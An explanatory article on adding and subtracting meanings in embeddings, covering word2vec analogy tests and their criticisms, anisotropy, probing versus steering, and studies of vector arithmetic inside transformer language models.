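# Adding and subtracting meanings in language model embeddings

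## What an embedding is and what it means to add meanings

In natural language processing, an embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a model assigns to a word, a text or an image. Training places the vectors of items with related meanings near one another. The idea is old. In 1957 the linguist John Rupert Firth argued that the words that appear around a word characterise it, and early search systems already stored documents as vectors. Interest in adding and subtracting such vectors dates mostly from 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman". That year they also released word2vec, a tool that learns one vector per word from a large body of text. Researchers have since tried the same arithmetic on whole sentences and on the internal states of large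 language models, to search documents, edit text and change how a model answers.

A language model computes several kinds of vectors as it processes a sentence, and arithmetic that works on one kind may fail on another.

### From tokens to a text embedding

The model first splits the text into tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "dog" is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. The model looks up each token's input embedding, a row of numbers in a table, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual architecture of current language models, each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector on its own. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing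 and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as the sum of the token's input embedding and the outputs of all blocks up to that layer. A transformer therefore adds vectors as part of its normal operation, but this alone does not show that any one of those vectors corresponds to a meaning a person could name.

The information in a hidden state changes with depth. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that used linear classifiers to recover the input token from its hidden state. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, then fell, partly recovered, and fell again near the final layers, where the training objective increasingly shapes the vectors.

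A text of ten tokens has ten hidden states at every layer, but a search engine needs one vector per text. Pooling combines the token vectors into a single vector, called a text embedding. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model of the same name with 308 million parameters. The model passes the text through 24 layers with 768 numbers per token. It then averages the token vectors, maps the average to 3,072 numbers and maps that back to 768, so a sentence and a full page both end up as 768 numbers. The model also puts a short task description before the text, worded differently for queries and documents, so the same sentence can have two embeddings.

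Averaging (mean pooling) is only one option. In the many models that process text from left to right, only the last token has access to the whole input, as *Causal2Vec* (2025) points out. Developers therefore often use its hidden state as the embedding, but this biases the embedding towards the end of the text. Averaging, according to *NV-Embed* (2024), may dilute the key phrases. Schechter Vera and colleagues got their best average score from mean pooling, 53.6 against 52.6 to 53.1 for the alternatives. In *ReverseEOL* (2026) the last token did better, but there the prompt asked the model to condense the text into one word. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that last-token pooling can be unstable in left-to-right models. The best choice seems to depend on the training and the prompt.

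Mean pooling adds a text's token vectors and divides by their number, and the result is still an average of vectors after linear maps such as those in EmbeddingGemma. But each token vector already depends on the surrounding tokens, so it differs from the vector the word would have alone.

A static word embedding, as in word2vec or GloVe, is a lookup table that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, so all senses of "club" share a vector. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much information is lost by using one vector per word. It compared the hidden states of the same word in different sentences, such as "dog" in a sentence about running on a road and in one about bacon, in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. On average, a single fixed direction explained less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors. Words such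 as "the" and "of" varied among the most, even though they hardly have multiple senses. Findings about static vectors may therefore not hold for hidden states and need to be tested there.

### The operations

All the arithmetic in this field uses a few operations. The examples use the vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of two, but the rules are the same.

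| Operation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add matching coordinates | a + b = (7, 7) |
| Subtraction | Subtract matching coordinates | a − b = (−1, 1) |
| Scaling | Multiply every coordinate by one number | 2a = (6, 8) |
| Dot product | Multiply matching coordinates, then sum | a · b = 12 + 12 = 24 |
| Length | Square root of a vector's dot product with itself | ‖a‖ = √25 = 5 |
| Projection of a onto b | (a · b / b · b) times b | (24/25) b = (3.84, 2.88) |
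| Cosine similarity | a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction), and it ignores length. Replacing a by 2a doubles the dot product to 48 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. The projection of a vector onto a direction is the part of the vector that lies along that direction, and subtracting it leaves a vector with no component in that direction. For example, subtracting from a its projection onto b gives (−0.84, 1.12), whose dot product with b is zero. Researchers use this subtraction to delete a concept from a hidden state and see what changes.

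### Turning a vector back into a word or document

The result of adding or subtracting word vectors almost never equals the vector of an actual word. The usual way to get a word from it is nearest-neighbour search, which compares the result with every stored vector and returns the word whose vector is closest, usually measured by cosine. Suppose the result is (7, 7) and the stored vectors are (5, 6), (9, 2) and (1, 8). Their cosines with the result are 0.996, 0.84 and 0.79, so the search returns the word for (5, 6). It would return a word even if all three cosines were low. Getting a plausible answer therefore depends partly on which words are in the list, and a short list makes success easier.

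Comparing a query with every stored vector is practical for a vocabulary but much less so for millions of documents. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) reviews the approximate methods that vector databases use instead. HNSW links each vector to a few neighbours in a graph and hops through the graph towards the query. IVF sorts vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest the query. Product quantization compresses the vectors into short codes to save memory. Each method has a small chance of missing the true nearest neighbour.

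### Why a high cosine can mean little

In some models, the cosine between two unrelated texts is above 0.9, so a cosine of 0.9 does not always indicate strong similarity. This happens because embeddings often crowd together in one region of the space, a property called anisotropy. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine 0. If both gain a third coordinate of 10, representing a component that every vector in the model shares, their cosine rises to 100/101, or about 0.99, though the difference between them has not changed. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels the shared component, while adding them keeps it, so crowding affects some formulas more than others.

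Ethayarajh found that the average cosine between randomly chosen words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. He described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone. To correct for this, he computed the random-pair average for each layer and subtracted it from the measured similarities. For example, if a word's vectors in two contexts have a cosine of 0.95 in a layer where random pairs average 0.99, they are less alike than the vectors of an average random pair.

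Newer models differ widely. Parupudi (2026) measured nineteen of them in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, and six of those appear below. For comparison, the cosine between two independent random directions in 768 dimensions is typically within about 0.04 of zero.

| Model | Mean cosine of random text pairs | Share of variance in one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
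| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| multilingual-E5-large | 0.707 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |

The two columns measure different problems. In multilingual-E5-large, unrelated texts score 0.707, but no single coordinate dominates. In Parupudi's tests, no other simple measure was appreciably better than cosine for models without a dominant coordinate. A baseline score shared by all pairs does not change their order, so search still works, because it uses only the top of the list. But the baseline does ruin fixed thresholds. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a baseline of 0.75 and genuine links at 0.95, where no cut-off would separate the two across millions of items.

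When a few coordinates hold much of the variance, cosine ranks pairs less accurately. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced the cosine between tokens to a small set of such "rogue" dimensions. Parupudi removed the ten directions of largest variance from the nine most affected models, and the rank correlation between cosine and the labels of the test pairs rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions barely narrowed the gap between cosine and the best rival measure. Removing the ten highest-variance directions slightly hurt models whose variance was more evenly spread, because their leading directions carry real information.

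*IsoScore* (2021) disputes the image of the cone, arguing that an uneven space need not form one and that the average cosine between random pairs does not truly measure evenness. The table supports at least the second point. The average is still a useful baseline for interpreting an individual cosine, and it takes little compute to calculate. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) computes it from 10,000 random pairs at each layer. The pairs should come from the same model, layer and kind of text as the cosine being interpreted.

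Developers can also reduce crowding during training. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes others apart, and Schechter Vera and colleagues add a term that penalises the squared dot product between embeddings of different texts in a batch. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that similarity and retrieval tasks generally favour maximum spread, but classification and clustering may not.

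### Three claims about adding meanings

The statement that meanings can be added may refer to three different claims. The first is that the difference between two vectors can be reused on other words. The second, called additive composition, is that the vector of a whole is the sum of the vectors for its parts. The third is that adding a vector, called a steering vector, to a model's hidden states can change what the model does. Authors often conflate these claims under the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent features as directions, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

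To show that a difference is reusable, we estimate it from some word pairs and apply it to pairs not used in the estimate. The right word should then be the nearest neighbour more often than without the added difference. A single striking example is weak evidence, because related words already lie close together.

A test of additive composition should fit vectors for the parts using some wholes, add those vectors to predict the embedding of a whole left out of the fit, and measure the error. The result also needs a comparison. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Guo and colleagues found stronger additive structure when attributes were paired with their real embeddings than when the pairings were shuffled. If embeddings are exactly additive, swapping one part for another always changes the embedding by the same vector,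 so the difference can be reused across combinations. Conversely, if each such difference is the same in every combination, some set of part vectors adds up correctly, but these need not be the vectors the model gives to the parts when they stand alone.

To test a claim about how a vector affects a model's behaviour, researchers must add the vector while the model is running and observe the output. They then compare the effect with that of a random vector and with the side effects on unrelated text. This test applies to a finished text embedding only if another system takes that embedding as input.

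Many studies instead offer a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a hidden state. A probe's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe may have memorised words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts how researchers check for this by comparing probes with control tasks that assign random labels to word types. Even a probe that succeeds without memorising shows only that the information is present, so Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use.

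A model may not need the information that a probe can read from its hidden states. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to close nested brackets correctly. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could recover the nesting depth with a correlation of about 0.67, yet deleting the depth direction did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. The models may still have made some use of the depth information, since other interventions suggested that it helps direct attention. It is unknown whether large models show such a clear split. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects, where some middle-layer vectors influenced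 the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them.

The best direction for reading a concept (probing) may differ from the best one for changing it (steering). Suppose one coordinate holds the concept plus noise, and a second holds only the same noise. The best direction for reading the concept is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise. But texts with and without the concept differ on average only along (1, 0), so pushing a hidden state along (1, −1) also changes a coordinate that has nothing to do with the concept. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between the best probe and the average difference in three language models, holding the side effect on neutral text fixed. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the average difference than the best direction for probing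 was. The best truthfulness probe ranked true answers above false ones 96 to 98% of the time, but steering with it had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the average difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the average difference, so the loss from steering with a probe has to be measured for each concept.

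## The word analogy test, from word2vec to large language models

The best-known evidence that a difference between word vectors can be reused comes from a test published in 2013. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described the two training methods behind word2vec and a set of questions for comparing the resulting vectors. Each question has the form "a is to b as c is to what?" To answer it, a program computes

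b − a + c

and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. For "big is to biggest as small is to what?", it subtracts the vector for "big" from the vector for "biggest" and adds the vector for "small". The correct answer is "smallest". Researchers call the difference b − a an offset. If the offset captures the relation and nothing else, adding it to c should lead to the fourth word, d.

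### The 2013 questions

The test set has 19,544 questions in 14 families. Five families, with 8,869 questions, concern meaning or facts: common capitals, all capitals, currencies, American cities and their states, and male and female words. The other nine, with 10,675 questions, are mostly grammatical, such as plurals, past tenses and comparatives. Mikolov and colleagues wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions. A list of 68 American cities, for example, gave about 2,500 questions. Only an exact match counted as correct, so a synonym counted as a mistake. The program discarded the three input words before choosing its answer, and much of the later criticism concerns this rule.

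Vectors of 640 numbers from an earlier neural language model scored 24.6% on the questions. The best word2vec vectors, which had 1,000 numbers each and were trained on six billion words of news, scored 65.6%. Guessing from a vocabulary of a million words would almost never succeed. The training method mattered most for the factual questions. Skip-gram, which predicts the surrounding words from a given word, scored 50.0% on them, while continuous bag-of-words, which predicts a word from the average of its neighbours, scored 15.5% after training on the same text. On the grammatical questions, their scores differed by less than three percentage points.

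Mikolov and colleagues also tried averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one, and the accuracy of their best models rose by about ten percentage points. We would expect this if each offset contains the relation plus some noise specific to the pair. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) traces the regularity of these offsets to how often words occur together in the training text.

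### Harder questions and simpler baselines

GloVe later reached a reported accuracy of 75% on the same questions. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a larger benchmark, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), on which GloVe's accuracy was below 30%.

Part of the fall comes from the mix of questions. More than a quarter of the 2013 questions are about capitals, while fewer than 3% are about male and female words, so a model that does well on capitals gets a high total. BATS has 40 relations, divided equally into four groups: inflection (student, students), derivation (home, homeless), encyclopedic facts (Athens, Greece) and lexicographic relations such as synonyms (sofa, couch). Each relation has 50 word pairs, and combining every pair with the other 49 in its relation gives 98,000 questions. Lee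 and colleagues take the gap between the two scores as a sign that linear structure depends on the embedding model, the dataset and the relation.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found separate problems with the high scores on easy relations. He ran the formula on the 2013 questions with word2vec vectors and let the program return any word, including the three inputs. The word nearest to b − a + c was c itself (e.g. "small") in 93% of cases and b in another 5%.

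When the program is not allowed to return c, it returns the next candidate, which is often the closest neighbour of c. For plurals, this neighbour is usually the right answer. Linzen got 70% of the plural questions right by ignoring a and b and returning the word nearest to c. He even got 45% right when he moved c in the opposite direction to the offset. Across all families, the full formula scored 60% in his main set of vectors, and returning the nearest neighbour of c scored 24%. The formula beat this baseline in every family, so the offset contributes something, but a fair part of the formula's score does not depend on it.

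The totals can also rank sets of vectors misleadingly. Linzen compared vectors from three training runs that differed in how many neighbouring words counted as context. The run with the narrowest context had the lowest total, 53%, but its nearest-neighbour baseline was only 11%. Its vectors therefore gave the best evidence for consistent offsets.

Linzen also reversed the questions. A constant offset should work equally well in both directions, since going back only requires a change of sign. Yet accuracy on American cities fell from 69% to 17% when the question went from state to city. This may be because a state has many cities, but that cannot explain why accuracy on common capitals fell from 90% to 53%, since each country on the list has one capital. Across families, the changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline.

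*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) found the same pattern on BATS. When the inputs were allowed as answers, c was again the most common one. When they were excluded, accuracy fell as the distance between c and the correct answer grew, and in nearly 40% of the questions answered correctly, the answer was among the ten nearest neighbours of c. Excluding the inputs raises most scores but lowers a few, because it can make a question impossible. For example, if snow is to white as sugar is to what, the answer is "white", which is excluded because it is an input.

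Vectors can contain a relation even when the formula fails to recover it. Rogers and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a method that learned from many example pairs recovered relations that the formula had missed.

### Measuring the offsets directly

The criticism left open whether the offsets were irregular or the test was merely a bad way to measure them. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, tried to separate the two. Write o for the offset b − a. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of a candidate answer d is

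(c + o) · d = c · d + o · (d − c) + o · c

The term c · d is large when d resembles c. The term o · (d − c) is large when the step from c to d is parallel to the step from a to b, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The last term is the same for every candidate. In the word2vec vectors, c · d was by far the largest on average, so a candidate could win by being similar to c even if the step from c to d pointed in a different direction.

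Rogers and colleagues had suggested that the offsets are too short to move c far enough. But Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors, so the problem is their direction. If all word vectors have length 1, d scores higher than c only when o · (d − c) is greater than 1 minus the cosine of c and d. If o and d − c are also equally long, the cosine between them must be above 0.5, which means an angle below 60 degrees. The average cosine between offsets of the same relation was 0.295 for inflection and lower for the other three groups. This is well above the zero that Fournier and colleagues measured for random word pairs, but usually too low for the literal formula to rank d above c.

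Even parallel offsets could lead from countries to capitals in general without leading from France to Paris in particular. Country names lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, so the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction. When Fournier and colleagues randomly re-paired the words within the encyclopedic relations, the average cosine between offsets fell only from 0.198 to 0.170.

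Their alternative measure, the pairing consistency score, uses such re-paired words as its baseline. It keeps the first word of each pair, shuffles the second words, and compares the cosines between true offsets with those between shuffled offsets. The score is the chance that a random cosine from the true set is higher than a random one from the shuffled set, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means the correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means the true offsets are always more parallel. The results for word2vec on BATS were as follows.

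| Relation group | Accuracy, inputs excluded | Accuracy, inputs allowed | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.539 |

All four consistency scores are above chance, so the regularity is real, but it is strong only for grammar. It is slight for encyclopedic facts, although that average mixes capitals with relations such as animals and their sounds, and capitals alone may score higher. The encyclopedic row is also the only row where allowing input words as answers did not reduce accuracy, probably because some questions, like the one about sugar, have an input word as their correct answer.

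The choice of measure changes which vectors look best. Numberbatch, a set of embeddings that also draws on a database of general knowledge, scored 36.0% on inflection in the usual test, far below word2vec, but its pairing consistency was 0.924, the highest of the six sets compared. Fournier and colleagues conclude that researchers should drop the analogy test and report pairing consistency instead. That seems right for anyone asking whether a relation has a regular direction, but pairing consistency does not measure how often adding the offset will produce the right word.

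### A reusable update inside language models

Fournier and colleagues also tested GPT-2's input embeddings, before any layer has changed them. On encyclopedic relations, accuracy was 1.4% and pairing consistency was 0.513, barely above chance. GPT-2 can still answer many questions about capitals, so later layers presumably map the country to its capital.

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) looked for such arithmetic in models from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to BLOOM (176 billion). Normally a model converts a hidden state into word probabilities only after the last layer. Merullo and colleagues applied the same conversion after every layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there.

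In one example, the prompt gave GPT2-Medium a solved question about one country's capital and then asked for the capital of Poland. The model has 24 layers, numbered from 0. Its leading candidate was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18, then changed abruptly to "Warsaw" at layer 19 and did not change again. Similar sequences appeared when the task was to turn "brown" into "Brown" or to put verbs into the past tense. The change occurred roughly two-thirds of the way through models of very different sizes.

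The change usually coincided with the addition of a feed-forward block's output. That alone does not show that the added vector means "capital of". It might instead contain "Warsaw" and nothing more general. To find out, Merullo and colleagues moved the vector to another text:

1. They saved the feed-forward output that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw".
2. They wrote a text with no mention of capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times and cut off just before the next "China". The model is then about to predict "China".
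3. In the last few layers, they replaced the feed-forward outputs with the saved vector.
4. They checked whether the prediction moved towards "Beijing".

On average, the correct capital rose from roughly tenth place among the candidates to third, and it became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases. The vector for uppercasing succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and the one for the past tense in 7.8%. In about 37% of the capital cases the vector had no real effect, perhaps because GPT2-Medium had only weak associations between some countries and their capitals. So a vector taken from a single prompt carries over to other countries, though it often fails to produce the answer on its own.

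Replacing the feed-forward outputs also removes whatever those blocks normally add, so the effect might come from the removal. Another experiment with GPT2-Medium makes this unlikely. On questions whose answer is a capitalised colour word, the intact model scored 41%, and removing the top third of the feed-forward blocks reduced this to 4.5%. Adding the uppercasing vector in their place brought accuracy back up to 29.5%, while subtracting it instead reduced accuracy to zero.

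### Why the update serves only recall

The colour questions also show when the model needs the update. Merullo and colleagues prepared two versions that differ by one letter. In one, the answer in the solved example is "Silver", so the model must turn "brown" in the prompt into "Brown", which appears nowhere in the text. In the other, the example's answer is "silver", and the model only has to copy "brown". Removing 24 feed-forward blocks from BLOOM cut accuracy by 17% on the copying version and by 73%, to 1%, on the version that required capitalisation.

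They found a similar contrast with capitals. When the prompt already stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, GPT2-Medium's leading candidate became "Warsaw" at layer 16 without first being "Poland". Attention blocks can copy a word from earlier in the text, so the model does not have to compute the capital from the country. When the answer is absent, the model must get it from what it learned in training, and the feed-forward blocks appear to supply it.

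Even for recall, the mechanism is not general. The intermediate stage was missing for three relations that are not one-to-one: animals and their kinds, people and their nationalities, and countries and their languages. GPT2-Medium still answered over 70% of the nationality and language questions correctly, so it must have another way of recalling them. A constant offset could not represent such a relation exactly, because Balzac and Voltaire would need identical vectors for the same offset to lead from both to "French".

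The evidence is also uneven across models. Merullo and colleagues ran the transplant experiments mainly on GPT2-Medium, where they had to choose the layers by hand. In GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, the uppercasing vector worked well, but the other two vectors had weaker effects. For BLOOM, the largest model, the evidence consists of the layer-by-layer predictions and the removal of feed-forward blocks, and no transplant shows that the model uses a reusable capital vector.

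### Analogies between hidden states

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, returned to the original formula and applied it to the hidden states of Llama-2-7b. With the raw states, the formula answered 47% of the capital questions correctly. The researchers suspected that other information in the states was interfering. The hidden state for "boat", for example, has to encode the word's spelling, first letter and part of speech as well as its meaning.

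An invented example shows how this can spoil the arithmetic. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates, for the nation, for whether the word names a capital, and for spelling:

| Word | Nation | Capital | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Athens | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| China | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Beijing | 3 | 3 | −2 |

Athens − Greece + China gives (3, 3, 9). Its cosine is 0.85 with China and 0 with Beijing, so the search returns "China". Without the spelling coordinate, the result is (3, 3), which is the vector for Beijing.

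In a real model, no single coordinate holds the spelling. Feucht and colleagues therefore used the model's own attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. An earlier paper from the same group, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), had identified heads that copy the meaning of a word or phrase (concept heads) and distinguished them from heads that copy its exact tokens (token heads). The method has five steps:

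1. Put the same phrase before every word in the task, such as "She travelled to" for places, and run each word through the model separately. Keep the hidden state of the word's last token at a chosen layer.
2. For each concept head, take two matrices from the model. One compresses the hidden state of 4,096 numbers into a much shorter vector. The other expands that vector back to 4,096 numbers. Their product describes what the head copies from a hidden state and what it drops.
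3. Add up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads. The sum is a single matrix, L, which Feucht and colleagues call the concept lens.
4. Multiply every word's hidden state by L.
5. Compute L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China) and look for the nearest transformed word.

Matrix multiplication is linear, so step 5 gives the same vector as doing the arithmetic on the raw states and then applying L. The lens helps by changing which differences count in the search for the nearest word. A mismatch in spelling matters less if the concept heads do not copy spelling.

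With the concept lens, accuracy on capitals rose from 47% to 80%, about what the model itself achieves when prompted with five solved examples. Feucht and colleagues built the same kind of matrix from the token heads for word forms, such as "code" to "coding" and "dance" to "dancing", and accuracy rose from about 30% to about 80%.

Two comparisons suggest that the choice of heads matters. On capitals and family words, the concept lens did better than both the token lens and a matrix built from all the heads. For word forms such as "coding", the token lens did best. Plural nouns worked with either lens, perhaps because "cows" differs from "cow" in both meaning and spelling, but plural verbs worked only with the token lens. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, however, neither lens beat the sum of all heads.

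The lens keeps at least part of every direction, so it is not strictly a projection. Each head passes on only a small part of the hidden state, but 80 heads together cover all 4,096 dimensions. Most of these dimensions were unnecessary, since accuracy did not fall when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest directions of each matrix.

These scores are not comparable with the 75% reported for GloVe. Feucht and colleagues looked for each answer only among the words in the task, and the 2013 list of common capitals has 46 words, while the earlier tests used vocabularies of up to a million. But they left the input words among the candidates, which makes the test harder, and many of the remaining errors were input words. The comparison with prompting may also favour the arithmetic, since a prompted model presumably has to choose from its whole vocabulary.

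The formula works poorly for some relations with every lens. For opposites, the step from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the step from "impossible" back to "possible", which only a zero vector satisfies. Accuracy was also low on many tasks in which several words share one answer, and the update in GPT2-Medium was similarly absent for nationalities.

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the difference between Athens and Greece under the concept lens may be the same kind of vector that later feed-forward blocks add to turn "Poland" into "Warsaw". This is still speculation, since the first vector comes from Llama-2-7b and the second from GPT2-Medium. A direct test would be to add the Athens − Greece difference to Llama's hidden state for another country and check whether the model then predicts that country's capital.

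## Why the arithmetic works for some concepts and fails for others

Vector arithmetic in word2vec works well for plurals and badly for synonyms, though neither relation is labeled in the training data. The model learns only from which words occur near each other, so an explanation of the regular offsets has to start from those co-occurrences.

Let P(i) be the probability of word i in a text, and P(i, j) the probability of finding words i and j close together. The ratio

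M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))

is 1 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 2 if they do so twice as often. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2014 that word2vec in effect factorises a table of PMI values. That is, it looks for vectors whose dot products match the PMI of each pair of words.

### Words as lists of attributes

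Korchinski and colleagues derive exact analogies from one assumption about these counts. Their model describes each word by d attributes, such as royal or not, male or female, and noun or adjective, each with the value +1 or −1. Each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others, so M(i, j) is a product of d factors, one per attribute. Each attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1. If its two values are equally common, its factor is 1 + s for two words that agree on it and 1 − s for two words that differ.

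The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so PMI has one term per attribute. If a and b are the values of the attribute for the two words, the term is

log(1 + s·a·b) = δ + γ·a·b

with δ = ½ log(1 − s²) and γ = ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s)). Now give each word a vector with one coordinate per attribute, equal to √γ or −√γ depending on the word's value. The dot product of two such vectors is the sum of the γ·a·b terms, which matches the PMI up to a constant that is the same for every pair.

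Changing one attribute flips the sign of one coordinate and leaves the others unchanged. The offset from male to female is therefore the same for kings, actors and uncles, and every analogy holds exactly, regardless of how strong the attributes are. Training may produce a rotated copy of these vectors, but the analogies still hold because rotation doesn't change how vectors add and subtract. Korchinski and colleagues prove the same result for attributes with one common and one rare value.

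Without the logarithm the result fails. For two attributes, multiplying out the factors gives

M = 1 + s₁a₁b₁ + s₂a₂b₂ + s₁s₂(a₁a₂)(b₁b₂)

The last term needs its own coordinate, which holds the product of the word's two attributes. Going from male to female lowers this coordinate for royal words and raises it for the others, so no single offset works for both groups.

### The example of king and queen

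Take four equally common words and two attributes, royal and male, each with s = 0.5. Two words that share both attributes have a ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Words that share one have 0.75, and words that share neither have 0.25. Factorising the ratios and the PMI values gives these vectors:

| Word | Royal | Male | From the ratios | From PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | +1 | +1 | (1, .71, .71, .5) | (.74, .74) |
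| man | −1 | +1 | (1, −.71, .71, −.5) | (−.74, .74) |
| woman | −1 | −1 | (1, −.71, −.71, .5) | (−.74, −.74) |
| queen | +1 | −1 | (1, .71, −.71, −.5) | (.74, −.74) |

The dot products in the fourth column reproduce the ratios. For king and man, for example, 1 − .5 + .5 − .25 = .75. But king − man + woman is (1, .71, −.71, 1.5), which matches queen in the first three coordinates and is off by 2 in the last. The result is 1.73 from both king and woman but 2 from queen, so a search over all four words would not return queen. The usual analogy test would miss this error because it excludes the three input words, which leaves only queen.

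With the PMI vectors, the result is (.74, −.74), exactly the vector for queen. (The fifth column omits the constant −0.29 that all pairs share.) This works because each attribute that two words do not share lowers the PMI by 1.10, from 0.81 to −0.29 to −1.39. The ratio falls by 1.5 for the first unshared attribute but by only 0.5 for the second.

Real training falls between the two columns. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) starts from an earlier result that models like word2vec approximately factorise 2(M − 1)/(M + 1), which is close to the logarithm when M is near 1. In our example, using this function shrinks the product coordinate from 0.5 to 0.19. Queen is then the nearest word, at a distance of 0.75 compared with 1.45 for both king and woman, though the analogy is no longer exact.

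With four words, we could factorise the ratios and drop the product coordinate, because it is the smallest. With more attributes of unequal strength, a product can be larger than a single attribute. For strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product of the first two is 0.72, so a method that keeps the largest coordinates includes this product before the weakest attribute. Korchinski and colleagues find that ratios give nearly perfect analogies only if all attributes are weak and about equal in strength, and the vectors have at most d + 1 dimensions.

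### Earlier theories and the tests on Wikipedia

Earlier explanations also started from co-occurrence. One assumed that for any word x, the probability of x near "king" divided by its probability near "queen" roughly equals the same ratio for "man" and "woman". Ethayarajh, Jurafsky and Krishna proved in 2019 that analogies follow if this equality is exact and the vectors reproduce the whole PMI table. Korchinski and colleagues object that the proof does not establish how good the approximation is or how many dimensions the vectors need. In their own model the equality holds automatically, because "king" and "queen" differ only in the factor for gender, as do "man" and "woman".

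Other theories describe text as a random walk through a hidden space of meanings, where words that lie close together also occur together. A 2016 version by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues assumes that this space looks the same in every direction, which would make the main coordinates of the PMI table about equally important. But in the Wikipedia data of Korchinski and colleagues, the coordinates vary widely in importance, and the most important ones correspond to recognisable differences in meaning.

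The paper that proposed this model tested it on the 2013 analogy questions, using vectors built directly from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words. Vectors from the logarithm scored higher than vectors from the ratios, and the accuracy of the logarithm vectors levelled off as dimensions were added. The pattern was sharper in simulated text with eight attributes. With eight or more dimensions, the logarithm gave 100% accuracy for any mix of strengths, while the ratios lost accuracy as weaker coordinates were added.

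Real counts are noisy, and most combinations of attributes have no word, but neither problem did much harm in the simulations. Analogies still worked with random errors in every count. They also worked after 85% of the words were deleted from a vocabulary with twelve attributes, which removed more than 97% of the word pairs. This is because every word in the vocabulary provides evidence about each attribute. As the number of words N grows, the weight of an attribute in the table grows in proportion to N, but the weight of random errors grows only with √N. Using too many dimensions can still make analogies less accurate, because the extra coordinates eventually fit the noise.

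The same reasoning explains a finding from 2020 that had looked odd. Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence containing both members of a pair such as king and queen, and the analogies still worked. Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for such pairs in the Wikipedia table to zero and also saw little loss. The offset from king to queen comes from how each word occurs with thousands of other words, and depends little on how often the two appear together.

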